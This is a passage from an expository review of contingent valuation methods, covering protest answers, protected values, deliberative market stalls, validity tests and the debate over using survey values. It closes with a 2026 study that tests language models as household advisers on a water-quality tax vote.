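Researchers can also ask protesters to reconsider. *‘When to Take “No” for an Answer’?* (Atkinson, Morse-Jones and colleagues, 2012) tested an entreaty, a text of about half a page asking people to set aside their objections and think only about the outcome.

Their first experiment was a survey of 601 London households about expanding nature reserves in developing countries by 30%, paid for through income tax. Earlier interviews had shown that people worried about corruption and ineffective management. About half the questionnaires included an entreaty that called these concerns valid but asked respondents to value the program as if it would succeed. The protest rate was 17.7% without the entreaty and 11.6% with it.

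But true zeros also fell, from 43 to 33, in samples of about the same size. The drop is small enough to be due to chance. If it is real, the entreaty may have pressured everyone to offer something, including people who had no interest in the reserves. After the researchers removed protesters and outliers, the average was about £40 in both groups.

The other experiment concerned a reservoir and related investments that would reduce the risk of severe water shortages in the area served by Thames Water, a private company. Customers would pay through their water bills. Of 746 people interviewed, 187 protested, many of them because of higher bills, company profits or leaking pipes. Only the protesters heard the entreaty to "put aside any concerns you may have about water companies". When the interviewer then repeated the question, 56 of the 187 (30%) offered money.

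The researchers estimate that these 56 people offered an average of £25.60 a year, compared with £30.17 for people who had offered money at once. Their incomes and other characteristics predicted £33.77. Atkinson and colleagues consider two explanations. These people may have placed a real but modest value on the good, which their protest had hidden, or they may have taken the entreaty as a hint that their answer was wrong and named a small sum to satisfy the interviewer. People who had found the survey difficult were more likely to change their answer, which fits the second explanation somewhat better.

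Adding the 56 new offers lowered the average only slightly, from £25.30 to £25.00, with the remaining 131 protesters excluded. Counting those 131 as zero would have lowered it to about £20.60. The entreaty therefore left most of the problem of how to code protest answers unsolved.

The interviewer's follow-up request may also have changed the question. Respondents had judged a reservoir that a private company would build and charge for, and were now asked to value secure water from no particular source. Those who thought that the way of securing the water supply mattered as much as having one were less likely to give in and state a value, though this result was significant only at the 10% level. They may have refused even though they understood the request. Atkinson and colleagues acknowledge the argument that such objections are part of people's true preferences for the whole package, but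 they wanted to measure the value of the outcome.

### When no sum is enough

Some people who refuse to name a price may hold a lexicographic preference. The term comes from dictionary order, in which the second letter matters only when the first letters are the same. Someone with a lexicographic preference for wildlife over money prefers the option with more wildlife, however much it costs, and considers money only when the amounts of wildlife are equal.

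Such a person would give up her whole income M for any improvement from Q₀ to Q₁. The equation that defines WTP has no solution for her, because she would rather pay any sum she has than go without the improvement. No compensation would be enough for a loss, so her WTA is infinite. A milder version of the preference might apply only after she has covered her basic needs. If she earns $40,000 and needs $25,000 to live on, she would pay the other $15,000 for the smallest improvement.

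Hardly anyone offers such sums in a survey. Hart and Latacz-Lohmann (2001), in *The Indifference Curve, Motivation, and Morality in Contingent Valuation*, discuss the puzzle using results from the New England survey. In that survey, 79% of respondents agreed that all species have a right to exist whether or not they benefit people, yet many refused to pay anything. Spash and Hanley (1995) reported that a significant share of their respondents refused to trade biodiversity for other goods. They also found that people had a very limited understanding of what biodiversity is, so some may have been responding to the word without understanding it well.

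A lexicographic preference cannot explain a zero by itself. If the eagle will disappear without the fund, someone who puts eagles above money should agree to pay any amount she can afford. If she refuses, she must have a further reason. She may deny any duty to pay for something that others are destroying, doubt that her money will help, or think it wrong to take part in the bargain. Researchers overlook such reasons when they treat every ethical refusal as evidence of a lexicographic preference. The possibility of such reasons also weakens the case for replacing the zero with a very large sum, because respondents who deny a duty to pay may still accept ordinary trade-offs in other settings.

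The feeling of taking part in something wrong is easier to see when people receive money. Hart and Latacz-Lohmann describe an experiment by Boyce and others in which some participants could buy a small Norfolk pine and others could sell one. Some learned that the researchers would destroy any tree they ended up with, so anyone who sold a tree would share responsibility for its death. Knowing this raised the sums people offered or demanded, and it widened the gap between WTP and WTA.

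### Protected values

Psychologists have studied such refusals as protected values, which people resist trading for anything else, especially money. Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, propose that these values come from rules about actions. People care about their own part in a transaction as well as its results. For example, people with a protected value for forests tend to say that they should not buy shares in a company that destroys them, even if the purchase would not affect any forest. They also tend to say that destroying a large forest is no worse than destroying a small one. A person who follows a rule against destroying forests has no reason to offer more for a larger area, so protected values could cause some scope test failures.

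If researchers take these answers literally, one person can decide the outcome for everyone. Baron and Leshner (2000) point out in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* that the average value of a forest is infinite if even one respondent's value is infinite. If another respondent places an infinite value on something else the money could buy, no decision is possible. Baron and Leshner therefore tested whether people would stick to their refusals when questioned.

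They began by reading 13 actions to 50 students and asking whether each could be acceptable if the benefits were great enough. On average, students ruled out 57% of the actions. About 58% would never accept cutting down an old-growth forest, and 90% would never accept a company dumping its waste in a river. When the interviewer asked for a benefit that might justify an action they had ruled out, students thought of one about half the time, but they withdrew only about 10% of their refusals.

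In a later controlled experiment, some participants had to think of exceptions for half the items. The rate of protected values fell from 48% to 34% for these items and stayed at about 46% for the others. This relative drop of about 30% is close to the share of Thames Water protesters who gave in to the entreaty. The participants may have changed their answers because they reflected, or because they noticed what the researchers wanted.

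Most of the exceptions also had little to do with prices. Of the 51 protected values that people reconsidered, they came up with a like-for-like exception for 20, such as losing one species to save more species, and a trade for something different for only 9. Someone who would let one species die out to save ten accepts a trade-off without agreeing that a species has a dollar value.

Refusals softened more when the harm was unlikely. Baron and Leshner asked 49 people whether they would approve a genetically engineered wheat that might cause allergic reactions or the extinction of wild plants, in return for benefits such as less child malnutrition. When the benefit was certain, people approved the wheat in these shares of cases:

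| Chance of harm | No protected value | Protected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 86% | 43% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 72% | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51% | 10% |
| 1 in 10 | 34% | 8% |

If a loss is infinitely bad, a small chance of it is infinitely bad too, so people with a protected value should never have approved any risk of it. They may have rounded a chance of 1 in 10 million down to zero. But in a further experiment, their answers also depended on the number of harmful events, which should not have mattered if their values were absolute. Baron and Leshner conclude that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held" and suggest asking about small or unlikely harms first, then extrapolating to larger ones. They leave open whether respondents would accept the extrapolation. Many people in the table would accept a tiny risk for a large benefit but refuse a considerable risk, and extrapolating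 from their answers about tiny risks would not show where they start to refuse.

In earlier experiments, people with protected values were especially unwilling to cause harm to prevent greater harm, which is consistent with following a rule against certain actions. *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects* instead links strong protected values to a duty to act. Its participants with such values also made the same choices whether the researchers described the outcomes as gains or losses, while the wording affected the choices of participants with few protected values. By that measure, the people who refuse trade-offs had more stable preferences, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they had not thought about the matter.

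### The objection that the question is wrong

The philosopher Mark Sagoff distinguishes between what people want for themselves as consumers and what they think, as citizens, their community should do. Asking a juror what he would pay for a conviction would not show whether the defendant is guilty, and for Sagoff, asking people what they would pay to save a species makes a similar mistake. Halstead and colleagues cite his description of protest zeros as "refusals to sell", which a better questionnaire is unlikely to remove.

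The economists Arild Vatn and Daniel Bromley argued in 1994 that a single sum cannot capture everything that matters about an environmental good, and that people can make sound choices about such goods without pricing them. If they and Sagoff are right, a protest can be a valid answer to a badly posed question. In that case, a researcher who drops the protesters discards evidence against the method and averages only the answers of people who accepted the question.

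Economists answer that the trade-off remains even when people refuse to name a price. A government that spends money on eagles has less for hospitals, and its budget implies a value for both even if nobody states one. Robert Mitchell and Richard Carson add that people who act on ethical beliefs get satisfaction from doing so, so their choices count as ordinary preferences. Hart and Latacz-Lohmann call this a matter of definition. Nobody can refute it, because it treats whatever people choose as what satisfies them most. But even if the preferences of someone who refuses to choose count in principle, the analyst still has no figure for them.

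Halstead and colleagues cite McGuirk, Stephenson and Taylor, who argue that respondents value a proposed policy and not just the good it provides. On this view, a protest can be a valid answer about the policy. Someone who wants secure water but rejects the reservoir, the water company and the bill is correctly reporting that this policy is worth nothing to her.

That argument is convincing when the survey stands in for a ballot, because a voter who dislikes the tax will vote against the measure however much she likes its aim. It is much less convincing in a damage claim over an oil spill, where the purpose of the lawsuit is to make the oil company pay. A respondent who says that the company should pay agrees with that purpose, yet counting her answer as zero would reduce the amount the company owes.

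Hart and Latacz-Lohmann conclude that surveys should ask about realistic policies rather than try to extract an abstract value for the good. Respondents' comments in the German survey support this conclusion. Very many objected to paying for a single improvement, such as pain relief for piglets or more space for chickens. They said they would pay around €10 more for a guarantee that the animals had been well treated in every respect.

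## Procedures that help respondents form a value

Asking about a realistic policy may satisfy people who object to the question, but it does little to help people who have never thought about the good. According to *Valuing the non-market benefits of wild goose conservation* (MacMillan, Philip and colleagues, 2002), respondents in an ordinary interview may spend as little as five minutes on the value question. In that time they must understand an unfamiliar project, work out how much they care about it, consider their household budget and state an amount to a stranger.

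The NOAA panel preferred to ask people for a yes or no to a stated cost, which is easier than naming a sum, but this does not seem to make them more sensitive to the amount of the good. Baron describes a large survey by Daniel McFadden in which people who had to name a sum offered 57% more for 57 wilderness areas than for one. Yes-or-no answers implied only 34% more, and also implied a higher value for one area than for three areas that included it.

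Other researchers have changed what happens before the valuation question is asked. In 1993, Robin Gregory, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic urged survey designers to act less like archaeologists uncovering a value and more like "architects, working to build a defensible expression of value" (quoted by Lienhoop and MacMillan, 2007, in *Contingent Valuation*).

### Announcing every good in advance

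In a survey about several goods, respondents often hear about them one at a time. Suppose a resident offers £30 for a path around a lake, believing it is the only good in the survey. The interviewer then adds cleaner water. To be consistent, the resident has to offer more than £30 for both, so she offers £45. If she had known about the water from the start, she might have offered £15 for the path and £40 for both.

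In *On visible choice sets and scope sensitivity*, Bateman, Cole and colleagues (2004) use the term "visible choice set" for the goods a respondent believes are on offer at a given moment. With stepwise disclosure, this set changes during the interview. With advance disclosure, the interviewer describes every good before asking about any of them, which is meant to reduce order effects.

The researchers tried both stepwise and advance disclosure in a survey about improvements to a lake in Norfolk, England, where each larger improvement included the smaller ones. People offered more for larger improvements in every version. With stepwise disclosure, those who began with the least valuable improvement offered more for it and for everything that followed. With advance disclosure, the order had no such effect. Some of the embedding effect may therefore come from surprise at what the interviewer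 offers next.

A later survey was less clear. Bateman, Cameron and Tsoumas (2006), in *Investigating the Characteristics of Stated Preferences*, asked 188 students about one scheme to protect human health from vehicle emissions, another to protect plants from power station emissions, and a third that combined them. Two of the five groups valued all three, with these mean sums (medians in brackets):

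| Disclosure | Health | Plants | Both together | Health and plants added up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise (38 people) | £84.61 (55) | £54.16 (30) | £113.29 (77.50) | £138.76 (90) |
| Advance (28 people) | £72.18 (50) | £44.50 (45) | £104.18 (90) | £116.68 (100) |

Advance disclosure halved the gap between the separate sums and the joint one, from about £25 to £12.50, but the gap remained statistically significant. Substitution could explain the remaining gap, because students valued each scheme as an alternative to the others. Overall, the type of disclosure made no significant difference to any of the three values. However, even with two further groups included, the survey could reliably detect only differences of about £50 or more between the means for the combined scheme.

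The student survey also could not repeat the main test from Norfolk, because no group with advance disclosure valued the plants first. The medians weakly suggest that advance disclosure reduces the effect of order. The median offer for plants was £47.50 when students valued them first, £30 when they came second without warning, and £45 when they came second after an announcement. The means do not follow this pattern.

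With advance disclosure, the designer must also decide which goods to list. Respondents who know about both air pollution schemes may still forget other public goods, such as hospitals. Bateman and colleagues also point out that when several public goods are on offer, respondents may have a strategic reason to misstate the value of one to influence which ones the government provides.

### Practice with the question

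Some respondents may have a fair idea of what they care about but no experience of answering valuation questions. Learning design contingent valuation repeats the valuation task so that they can gain this experience during the survey.

Bateman, Burgess and colleagues (2008), in *Learning design contingent valuation (LDCV)*, used this procedure to compare three views of preferences. The first is that people already have a value, which a single referendum question can reveal. The second is that they discover their value through repetition and experience. The third, known as coherent arbitrariness, is that an arbitrary starting number sets the level of people's answers, and their later answers are consistent with the first.

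Repeated valuation tasks can distinguish between respondents who already have firm values, those who are discovering their values, and those whose answers are coherent but arbitrary. Suppose half the respondents first see a cost of £5 and the other half a cost of £50, and estimated WTP for the first good is £20 in the £5 group and £40 in the £50 group. If respondents already had firm values, the two estimates should have matched from the start. If they are discovering their values, the gap should close as they value more goods. If their answers are coherent but arbitrary, both groups will rank the goods sensibly and offer more for larger amounts, but the £50 group will keep offering twice as much for everything. Both groups would then pass a scope test, so the test would not reveal that their values were arbitrary.

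According to the working-paper version of *Preference learning versus coherent arbitrariness*, the findings reject the first and third views and support convergence towards what standard theory expects. If so, people who are asked a single referendum question answer before they have had a chance to learn. But convergence shows only that the starting number has lost its influence, which could also happen if practice taught people to offer the same fair share for everything.

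In *Testing preference formation in learning design contingent valuation (LDCV)*, Aravena, Hutchinson and colleagues used advance information and repetition to examine how preferences form. They add a fourth possibility, that answers are both arbitrary and inconsistent. They note that policymakers have largely replaced single referendum questions with repeated ones, which are statistically more efficient. Many surveys therefore already give respondents practice.

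### Two meetings about geese

MacMillan and colleagues designed the market stall to give respondents more time and someone to talk to. They borrowed from citizens' juries, in which about a dozen people question witnesses over two or three days and agree on a recommendation. In a market stall, five to ten people attend two one-hour meetings a week apart. At the first, a moderator presents the project and answers questions, then each participant privately writes down an answer to the WTP question. During the week, participants keep a diary and can talk to their families. At the second meeting, they discuss anything still unclear and answer again.

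The first trial concerned wild geese in Scotland, which damage crops and for which the government compensates farmers. Eight groups with 52 members in total took part. They considered extra taxes of between £0.75 and £220 a year for ten years and indicated how certain they were that they would pay each amount. MacMillan and colleagues compared them with 51 people who answered the same questions in a home interview:

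| | First meeting | Second meeting | Interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean sum people would definitely pay | £3.67 | £4.49 | £15.29 |
| Mean sum people would probably pay | £12.83 | £8.79 | £23.02 |
| Answers that were a definite yes or no | 55% | 64% | 75% |

Interviewees offered over three times as much as participants at the second meeting and were more certain of their answers. That certainty may be misleading, since one interviewee admitted avoiding the uncertain answers for fear of prolonging the interview.

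MacMillan and colleagues suggest that the extra time may explain the lower sums. The week between meetings cannot be the main reason, because the sum people would definitely pay was already low at the end of the first meeting. The difference must come from something earlier, such as the longer presentation, the discussion or the sealed envelopes participants used for their answers. Interviewees had to answer aloud, and some may have named a generous sum to impress the interviewer. A few large answers also matter in samples this small, since one offer of £220 adds £4.31 to the mean of 51 people.

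The week between the meetings gave participants time to reconsider. Some visited the library or a bird reserve, and one lowered his offer after a television programme about tigers convinced him that tigers mattered more. By the second meeting, 20% of participants had raised the most they would definitely pay and 17% had lowered it. But the correlation between the two sets of answers was 0.59, and MacMillan and colleagues cite correlations of 0.5 to 0.7 from surveys that simply asked people again later. Some of the revisions may therefore have been only the usual variation between repeated answers.

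### The same information in a different setting

MacMillan and colleagues thought the market stall sums might be closer to what people would really pay, since hypothetical offers usually exceed actual payments. In the next trial, however, the market stall produced higher sums than the interviews, which weakens that argument.

In Iceland, Lienhoop and MacMillan asked people who would lose from hydroelectric schemes in a wilderness area for their WTA, and people who would gain for their WTP. There was only one meeting, and the researchers tried to keep everything but the discussion the same between the market stall and the interviews. Mean WTP was 21,326 krona (€243) in the market stall and 6,377 krona (€73) in interviews. Mean WTA was 780,107 krona in the market stall and 86,328 krona in interviews, but a few huge claims raised the market stall figure, and the medians were only 50,000 and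 25,500 krona.

By other measures, the market stall worked better. Only 3.8% of participants protested, compared with 16.1% of interviewees, and 23% gave no usable sum, compared with 37% of interviewees. None of the participants felt overloaded with information, while 37% of interviewees did. Income, attitudes and other characteristics explained about half the variation in WTA in the market stall and almost none in the interviews, although these models used only 22 and 24 people.

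The two groups differed in more than discussion. The researchers invited the market stall participants to a university and paid them €20 to €25. They approached interviewees in parks and airport waiting areas, where only 32% agreed to take part. Many interviewees just leafed through the information folder. Lienhoop and MacMillan classified 47% of interviewees as disengaged, compared with 6% of the market stall participants. However, they counted feeling short of time as a sign of disengagement, and they knew which group they were watching.

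They suggest that Icelandic interviewees offered less because the hydroelectric schemes were more complex and less familiar than geese. That is plausible, but it is an after-the-fact explanation, and the two trials also differed in the number of meetings, the payment method and the strength of opinion about the project.

Norwegian researchers held the information constant more successfully. They ran the coral survey in workshops because so few people knew about the reefs. Sandorf, Aanesen and Navrud (2016), in *Valuing unfamiliar and complex environmental goods*, then gave the same choice experiment to an internet panel, replacing the live presentation with videos. WTP was significantly lower online. Many panel members always chose to leave protection as it was, particularly those who rushed through the survey or thought it would have no consequences.

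Both samples received the same facts, so the facts cannot explain the difference. Workshop participants may have paid closer attention, or may have found it awkward to reject coral protection in front of the people who had just explained it. However, in *Willingness to pay to protect cold water corals*, Armstrong, Aanesen and colleagues (2019) found a preference for protection with both workshops and internet surveys in Norway and Ireland. In *Valuing Unfamiliar and Complex Ecosystem Services*, Sandorf (2016) concludes that internet panels can work for such goods if researchers take care over the information, discourage rushing and emphasise that the answers matter.

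### Building the sum from parts

Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed a more structured procedure in which respondents name the objectives that a good serves, weigh them against each other and only then decide on a sum of money. The method comes from multiattribute analysis and addresses the difficulty of judging an entire unfamiliar good at once.

Suppose a respondent considers plans for a reef and names two objectives, more young fish and more untouched seabed. The plans would increase the number of young fish by up to 40% and extend the reserve by up to 8,000 square kilometres, for a tax of up to £100 a year. She gives 100 points to the full increase in fish, 40 to the full extension and 80 to saving the £100. Each point is therefore worth £100/80 = £1.25 to her. A plan that achieves half the increase in fish and a quarter of the extension earns

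0.5 × 100 + 0.25 × 40 = 60 points,

so her WTP for it is 60 × £1.25 = £75. This assumes that the points add up and that each rises evenly with the amount. Baron notes that people may not value money so evenly.

The interviewer can check the weights by asking the respondent directly how much she would pay for the full extension. It has 40 points, so she should be willing to pay £50. If she would pay only £20, she has to decide which answer to change.

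This procedure makes values respond to scope, but partly by arithmetic. If the plan extended the reserve by half the maximum instead of a quarter, it would earn 70 points and her WTP would rise to £87.50, even if she had never thought about square kilometres. Her inattention could still affect the weights. If the questionnaire had described extensions of up to 16,000 square kilometres and she had still given the full extension 40 points, the first 2,000 square kilometres would be worth £6.25 to her instead of £12.50. Baron reports that people tend to ignore such ranges when they weigh one feature against another. But he and Greene found that comparing two expenditures made people more sensitive to quantity, which supports using direct comparisons.

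Listing the parts of a good might also inflate its value, because each part reminds people of a reason to pay. The student survey about air pollution found little sign of this. With stepwise disclosure, students offered a mean of £113 for the combined scheme after valuing both parts and £107 after valuing only the health scheme. With advance disclosure, the means were £104 and £100. Neither difference was significant.

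### Does the help create the value?

The main objection to helping survey respondents construct a value is that the process creates a value they did not hold before. A participant who leaves a meeting with a firm sum may have worked out what she thinks, or may have adopted the moderator's views.

Greater engagement and fewer protests do not show that a procedure helped respondents form a value, because persuading them could have the same effects. Finding that income and attitudes explain the answers better adds little evidence, because people can be persuaded in proportion to their income. Moderators also have to decide which arguments to encourage. MacMillan and colleagues want them to discourage strategic thinking, which they take to include working out a fair contribution instead of the most one would pay. This is necessary for measuring willingness to pay, but a participant may sincerely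 believe that she should pay only a fair share.

Researchers could test the objection by having two teams with opposite sympathies design the help separately. Suppose unaided respondents offer £20 for a reef on average. If those helped by the conservationists' team offer £35 and those helped by the fishing industry's team offer £33, the help has probably led respondents to a value of their own. If the second group offers £10 instead, the value depends on which team designed the help.

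To find out what moved the answers, researchers need random groups that differ in only one respect:

| Possible cause | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Information | Everyone answers alone, but only one group receives the additional facts |
| Practice | Both groups read about all the goods, but one values several others first |
| Time | Both groups read the same folder, but one answers at once and the other a week later |
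| Arguments from other people | Everyone reads alone, but one group also reads the transcript of a discussion |
| Presence of the group | One group reads the transcript and the other takes part in the discussion |
| Presence of the interviewer | One group answers aloud and the other in a sealed envelope |

MacMillan and colleagues recommend two similar tests, one in which respondents give sealed answers and one in which individuals get the same time and information as a group but no discussion. Their trial changed all of these conditions at once, except practice, so it shows their combined effect but not the effect of each. The Norwegian comparison rules out the facts as the cause but does not separate the effect of attention from that of pressure.

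Keeping answers private reduces the pressure but may not remove it, since people can come to agree with others in the room before they write anything down. Kenter (2016) notes that almost all environmental valuations, including deliberative ones, have elicited individual values. Individual values from deliberative studies can be compared with those from interviews, but they don't show what the group would have decided together.

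### Small samples and informed respondents

Meetings are expensive, so the samples are small. In the goose trial, the mean of £4.49 at the second meeting had a standard error of £1.22, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about £2.10 to £6.90. For a million households, that interval is about £2.1 million to £6.9 million a year.

Even this range may be too narrow, because people's answers are no longer independent once they have discussed the question together. If answers within groups of six have a correlation of 0.2, the variance of the mean doubles (1 + 5 × 0.2 = 2), and 52 participants provide as much information as 26 people interviewed separately. MacMillan and colleagues found no effect of group membership, but eight groups are too few to rule one out.

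Careful recruitment can make participants resemble the public in age and income, but after the meetings they know more than the public does, as the Norwegians did after the coral presentation. Using informed participants suits a survey that prepares for a ballot, but it is harder to justify when a court wants to know what a loss meant to people who had barely heard of the resource.

MacMillan and colleagues suggest using market stalls to adjust the results of larger interview surveys. But the adjustment would have to be worked out separately for each good, because it can go in either direction. Mean WTP in the market stall was 0.29 times the interview mean for the geese in Scotland, but 3.3 times the interview mean in Iceland.

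## Judging answers when no true value is known

In the Scottish goose trial, people at the second meeting said they would definitely pay an average of £4.49 a year, while people interviewed at home said they would pay £15.29. Nobody can check which sum is closer to what the geese are worth to them. As Bishop and Boyle (2018) explain in *Reliability and Validity in Nonmarket Valuation*, true willingness to pay can't be observed, because indifference between paying and going without is a state of mind. Psychologists have the same difficulty with intelligence, which they can only infer from test scores, so researchers in both fields have to judge their measures by indirect evidence.

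Bishop and Boyle compare a valuation method to an archer whose arrows are the method's estimates. The method is reliable if the arrows land close together and valid if they centre on the bullseye, which is the true value. Valuation researchers can't observe the true value, and they usually have only one or two estimates.

| Concept | Question | Usual check |
|---|---|---|
| Content validity | Do the description, the question and the analysis suit the value to be measured? | Expert review, focus groups, pilot surveys, the rate of protest answers |
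| Construct validity: theoretical | Do answers move as theory predicts? | Compare answers across costs, amounts of the good and incomes |
| Construct validity: convergent | Do different measures of the same value agree? | Compare the survey with an estimate from what people do, such as travel to a lake |
| Criterion validity | Do answers agree with a measure that people already trust? | Compare stated sums with cash payments |
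| Reliability | Would the same procedure give the same result again? | Examine standard errors and repeat the survey |
| Incentive compatibility | Is an honest answer in the respondent's own interest? | Work out the best answer under the rules of the question |
| Consequentiality | Do respondents believe that their answers may affect what is done and what they pay? | Ask them after the vote |

### Evidence from theory and other methods

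Content validity is a matter of judgment. Carson (2012) thinks it should be checked first and that an expert in questionnaire design can assess it easily. But experts disagree, as Carson's objection to the percentages in the bird survey shows.

Tests of theoretical validity are less subjective, but theory generally predicts only the direction of an effect. In nearly all surveys, support for a program falls as its cost rises, according to the OECD chapter. WTP also rises with income, but less than proportionally. Critics expected it to rise faster than income because they regard a clean environment as a luxury. Flores and Carson replied that economists call a good a luxury when the quantity people buy rises faster than their income. In a survey, everyone values the same fixed quantity, and WTP for that quantity can rise more slowly than income even if the good is a luxury. A wide range of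 results can therefore pass the income test, as with the scope test.

Testing convergent validity requires a second estimate. In the 616 comparisons that Carson and others collected, the survey estimate averaged 0.89 times the estimate from people's behaviour, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.81 to 0.96. Carson also notes that published ratios cluster near one and at very high values, as if researchers on each side had published the results they expected. Agreement between two methods would not show that either is accurate, because both can be wrong in the same direction.

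### Stated and real payments

The sales of strawberries and deer permits tested criterion validity, using cash payments as the benchmark. Carson cites a review by Murphy and others of experiments in which one group actually paid and another only said what it would pay. The median ratio of hypothetical to real WTP was 1.35, and a few very large ratios pulled the mean higher. In an earlier review cited in the OECD chapter, most ratios fell between 1.3 and 14.

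Researchers can run such tests only with goods they can sell or collect money for, and most have used private goods in a laboratory. The OECD chapter adds that people overstate what they would pay most often when the good is distant, complex and unfamiliar. A correction factor from the laboratory may therefore be too small for cold-water coral.

Carson doubts that these experiments say much about good surveys, because the experimenters repeatedly told the hypothetical group that its answers would have no effect on anything. His argument rests on incentive compatibility and consequentiality. Suppose a program is worth v to a respondent and would cost her t, and there is a probability p that her vote decides the outcome. Voting yes instead of no gains her

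p(v − t),

which is positive if the program is worth more than it costs and negative if it is worth less. However small p is, an honest vote is best for her. Carson and Groves showed that this requires a question with a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, no influence on later offers, and a payment that the authorities can enforce if the program goes ahead. If p is zero, she has no reason to answer honestly or dishonestly.

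An appeal for voluntary gifts does not meet these conditions. Someone who wants a bird reserve has an incentive to promise a generous gift, since a promise makes a fundraising campaign more likely, and then let others pay. Many of the large gaps between stated and real payments come from surveys about gifts, so they may reflect this strategy as much as the hypothetical nature of the question.

*Consequentiality and contingent values* (Poe and Vossler, 2012) calls the new approach to hypothetical bias "an emerging paradigm". In theory, a respondent who believes that the survey has some influence does best by answering honestly, but this incentive may be too weak to outweigh ordinary politeness. Suppose that saying yes also gives her satisfaction worth s from pleasing the interviewer. She will then vote yes whenever the cost t is less than v + s/p, where v is her true value and p is the chance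 she thinks her vote has of deciding the matter. If s is 5 cents and p is 1 in 1,000, she will accept costs up to $50 above her true value.

Ballots are a better criterion for public goods because voters face a compulsory cost. In a few American cases, researchers compared a survey with a real ballot proposition that had nearly the same wording. Carson reports that the survey and ballot results agreed well, and that the surveys understated support when researchers counted the undecided as votes against. But a ballot has only one cost, so agreement at that cost doesn't show whether a survey is accurate for the few people who would pay far more. Those people can account for much of the mean, as in the Alaska survey. There are no national ballots on goods that people value without using them.

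Some researchers try to correct overstatement within the survey. One way is to count an uncertain yes as a no. Champ and Bishop's experiment with real payments supports this, because people who were more certain of their answers were also more likely to agree to pay when asked. Another way is to warn respondents that people tend to overstate, or to ask them to swear to answer honestly. According to the OECD chapter, warnings reduce overstatement but don't eliminate it. A warning that everyone exaggerates could also lower answers that were already accurate.

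### The same survey repeated

Researchers test reliability by asking the same questions again. If they return to the same people within a few weeks, respondents may repeat their earlier answers, but if they wait for years, the true value may change. Loureiro and Loomis valued the effects of an oil spill in Spain in 2006 and again in 2009, and the first estimate was significantly higher. They attributed the drop to the recession, which is plausible, but the test can't separate a fall in value from unreliable answers.

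As in a scope test, the result also depends on sample size. Suppose individual answers have a standard deviation of $120. With 100 people in each survey, means of $50 and $80 do not differ significantly, so the method passes. With 10,000 people in each, means of $50 and $54 differ significantly, so the method fails even though the estimates are much closer together.

*The Reliability of Willingness-to-Pay Responses in the Contingent Valuation Method* uses a different standard, under which people may change their answers as long as their ranking by amount offered stays the same. A survey is perfectly reliable by that standard even if everyone offers twice as much the second time.

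A stable answer can still be wrong, because the questionnaire's bias stays the same. Suppose people would really pay $40 on average and a hypothetical question inflates their answers by the median factor of 1.35. The survey will give about $54 both this year and next, which is $14 too high each time.

### Is some number better than no number?

Diamond and Hausman wrote in 1994 that Congress will decide with or without a contingent valuation study, and that they preferred it to decide without one. In 2012, Hausman concluded that such studies should have "zero weight" in public decisions until researchers solve the method's long-standing problems. He named hypothetical bias, insensitivity to scope and the gap between WTP and WTA. He also examined a prominent study by recognised experts and judged its answers implausible and inconsistent. For oil spills, he pointed to habitat equivalency analysis,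 in which appointed trustees work out what spending would restore the environment.

Carson replied in the same journal that leaving a good out of a cost-benefit analysis gives it a value of zero, which is "never likely to be the right choice" for something the public cares about. Banning an activity outright is the opposite mistake, because it treats the good as priceless. A study by Hausman and others of lost recreation in Prince William Sound had put the direct loss from the *Exxon Valdez* spill at about $4 million, less than 0.2% of the Alaska survey's estimate. Carson accepts habitat equivalency for small injuries repaired nearby, but objects to it for large ones because it measures habitat and not public welfare. In his extreme example, someone could destroy the wetlands of San Francisco Bay and make up for it with prairie in Nebraska.

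He also argues that the anomalies occur outside surveys. In an experiment by Bateman and others, students' values for coffee and pizza failed an adding-up test. Horowitz and McConnell reviewed 45 studies and found that WTA averaged about seven times WTP, and that the gap was no smaller when people traded real goods. This is a good defence of the respondents, who behave in surveys much as they do elsewhere. It is less helpful to a judge who needs one figure, because in the same review WTA for public goods was on average ten times WTP.

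Kling, Phaneuf and Zhao (2012) state the dispute in the subtitle of *From Exxon to BP*: "Has Some Number Become Better Than No Number?" They try to answer it using criteria for validity and the theory and experiments published between the two oil spills. The economist Jayson Lusk, in *How Reliable Are Surveys of Public Opinion and Preference* (2012), describes their article as generally favourable to the method and groups it with Carson's. Whitehead (2013) also answered Hausman's criticisms, but wrote that the debate was still open.

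Neither side's conclusion follows for every survey. Giving the answers zero weight is right only if they contain no information about what people value, or if officials will misuse them. But Congress can weigh the value of a coastline without a dollar figure, so omitting one does not force it to treat the coastline as worthless. A biased estimate is more useful when we know the size of the bias. Suppose a program costs $40 per household and a survey gives a mean WTP of $200. If surveys overstate by a factor of about 1.35, the true value is near $148 and the program is clearly worthwhile. If the factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 14, the true value lies between $14 and $154, and we can't tell from the survey whether the program is worth its cost. The evidence points to the first case for familiar goods, but researchers have too few criterion tests to rule out the second for unfamiliar ones.

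### Six language models as household advisers

People now ask large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, questions that have no correct answer, such as whether a ballot measure is worth its cost. In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) propose judging the replies with the same framework. Catherine Kling was also one of the three economists who assessed contingent valuation in 2012.

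They used a published survey by Vossler and others about water quality in the Upper Mississippi, Ohio and Tennessee river basins. Its scale runs from Level 1, the natural state, to Level 6, extreme degradation. One program would improve every area by one level. A second would raise all areas worse than Level 3 to Level 3, and a third would raise all areas worse than Level 2 to Level 2, which includes everything in the second program and more. Each program could cover the household's own watershed, a watershed of the same size elsewhere, or the whole study region, which is about 25 times larger and contains the home.

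Alexander and Kling told each model that it was advising a four-person household with an income of $35,000, $75,000 or $200,000. The model could reason freely but had to end with a yes or no to a tax of $20 to $3,000 a year for five years. They tested six models, three from Anthropic and three from OpenAI. Each combination of nine scenarios, ten tax amounts and three incomes was repeated ten times per model, for a total of 16,200 votes.

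Two of the older models failed the most basic test, that support should fall as the tax rises. At an income of $75,000, Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 votes on the two watersheds, even when the tax was $3,000 a year for five years. GPT-4o mini still voted yes 87% of the time at the highest tax. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o responded to cost when the watershed was elsewhere, but voted yes almost regardless of cost when it was the household's own. Only the two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, showed clearly falling support, to 0% and 8% at $3,000 a year.

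Alexander and Kling took a model's WTP to be the first tax at which fewer than half its votes were yes. The results on scope and income were mostly good:

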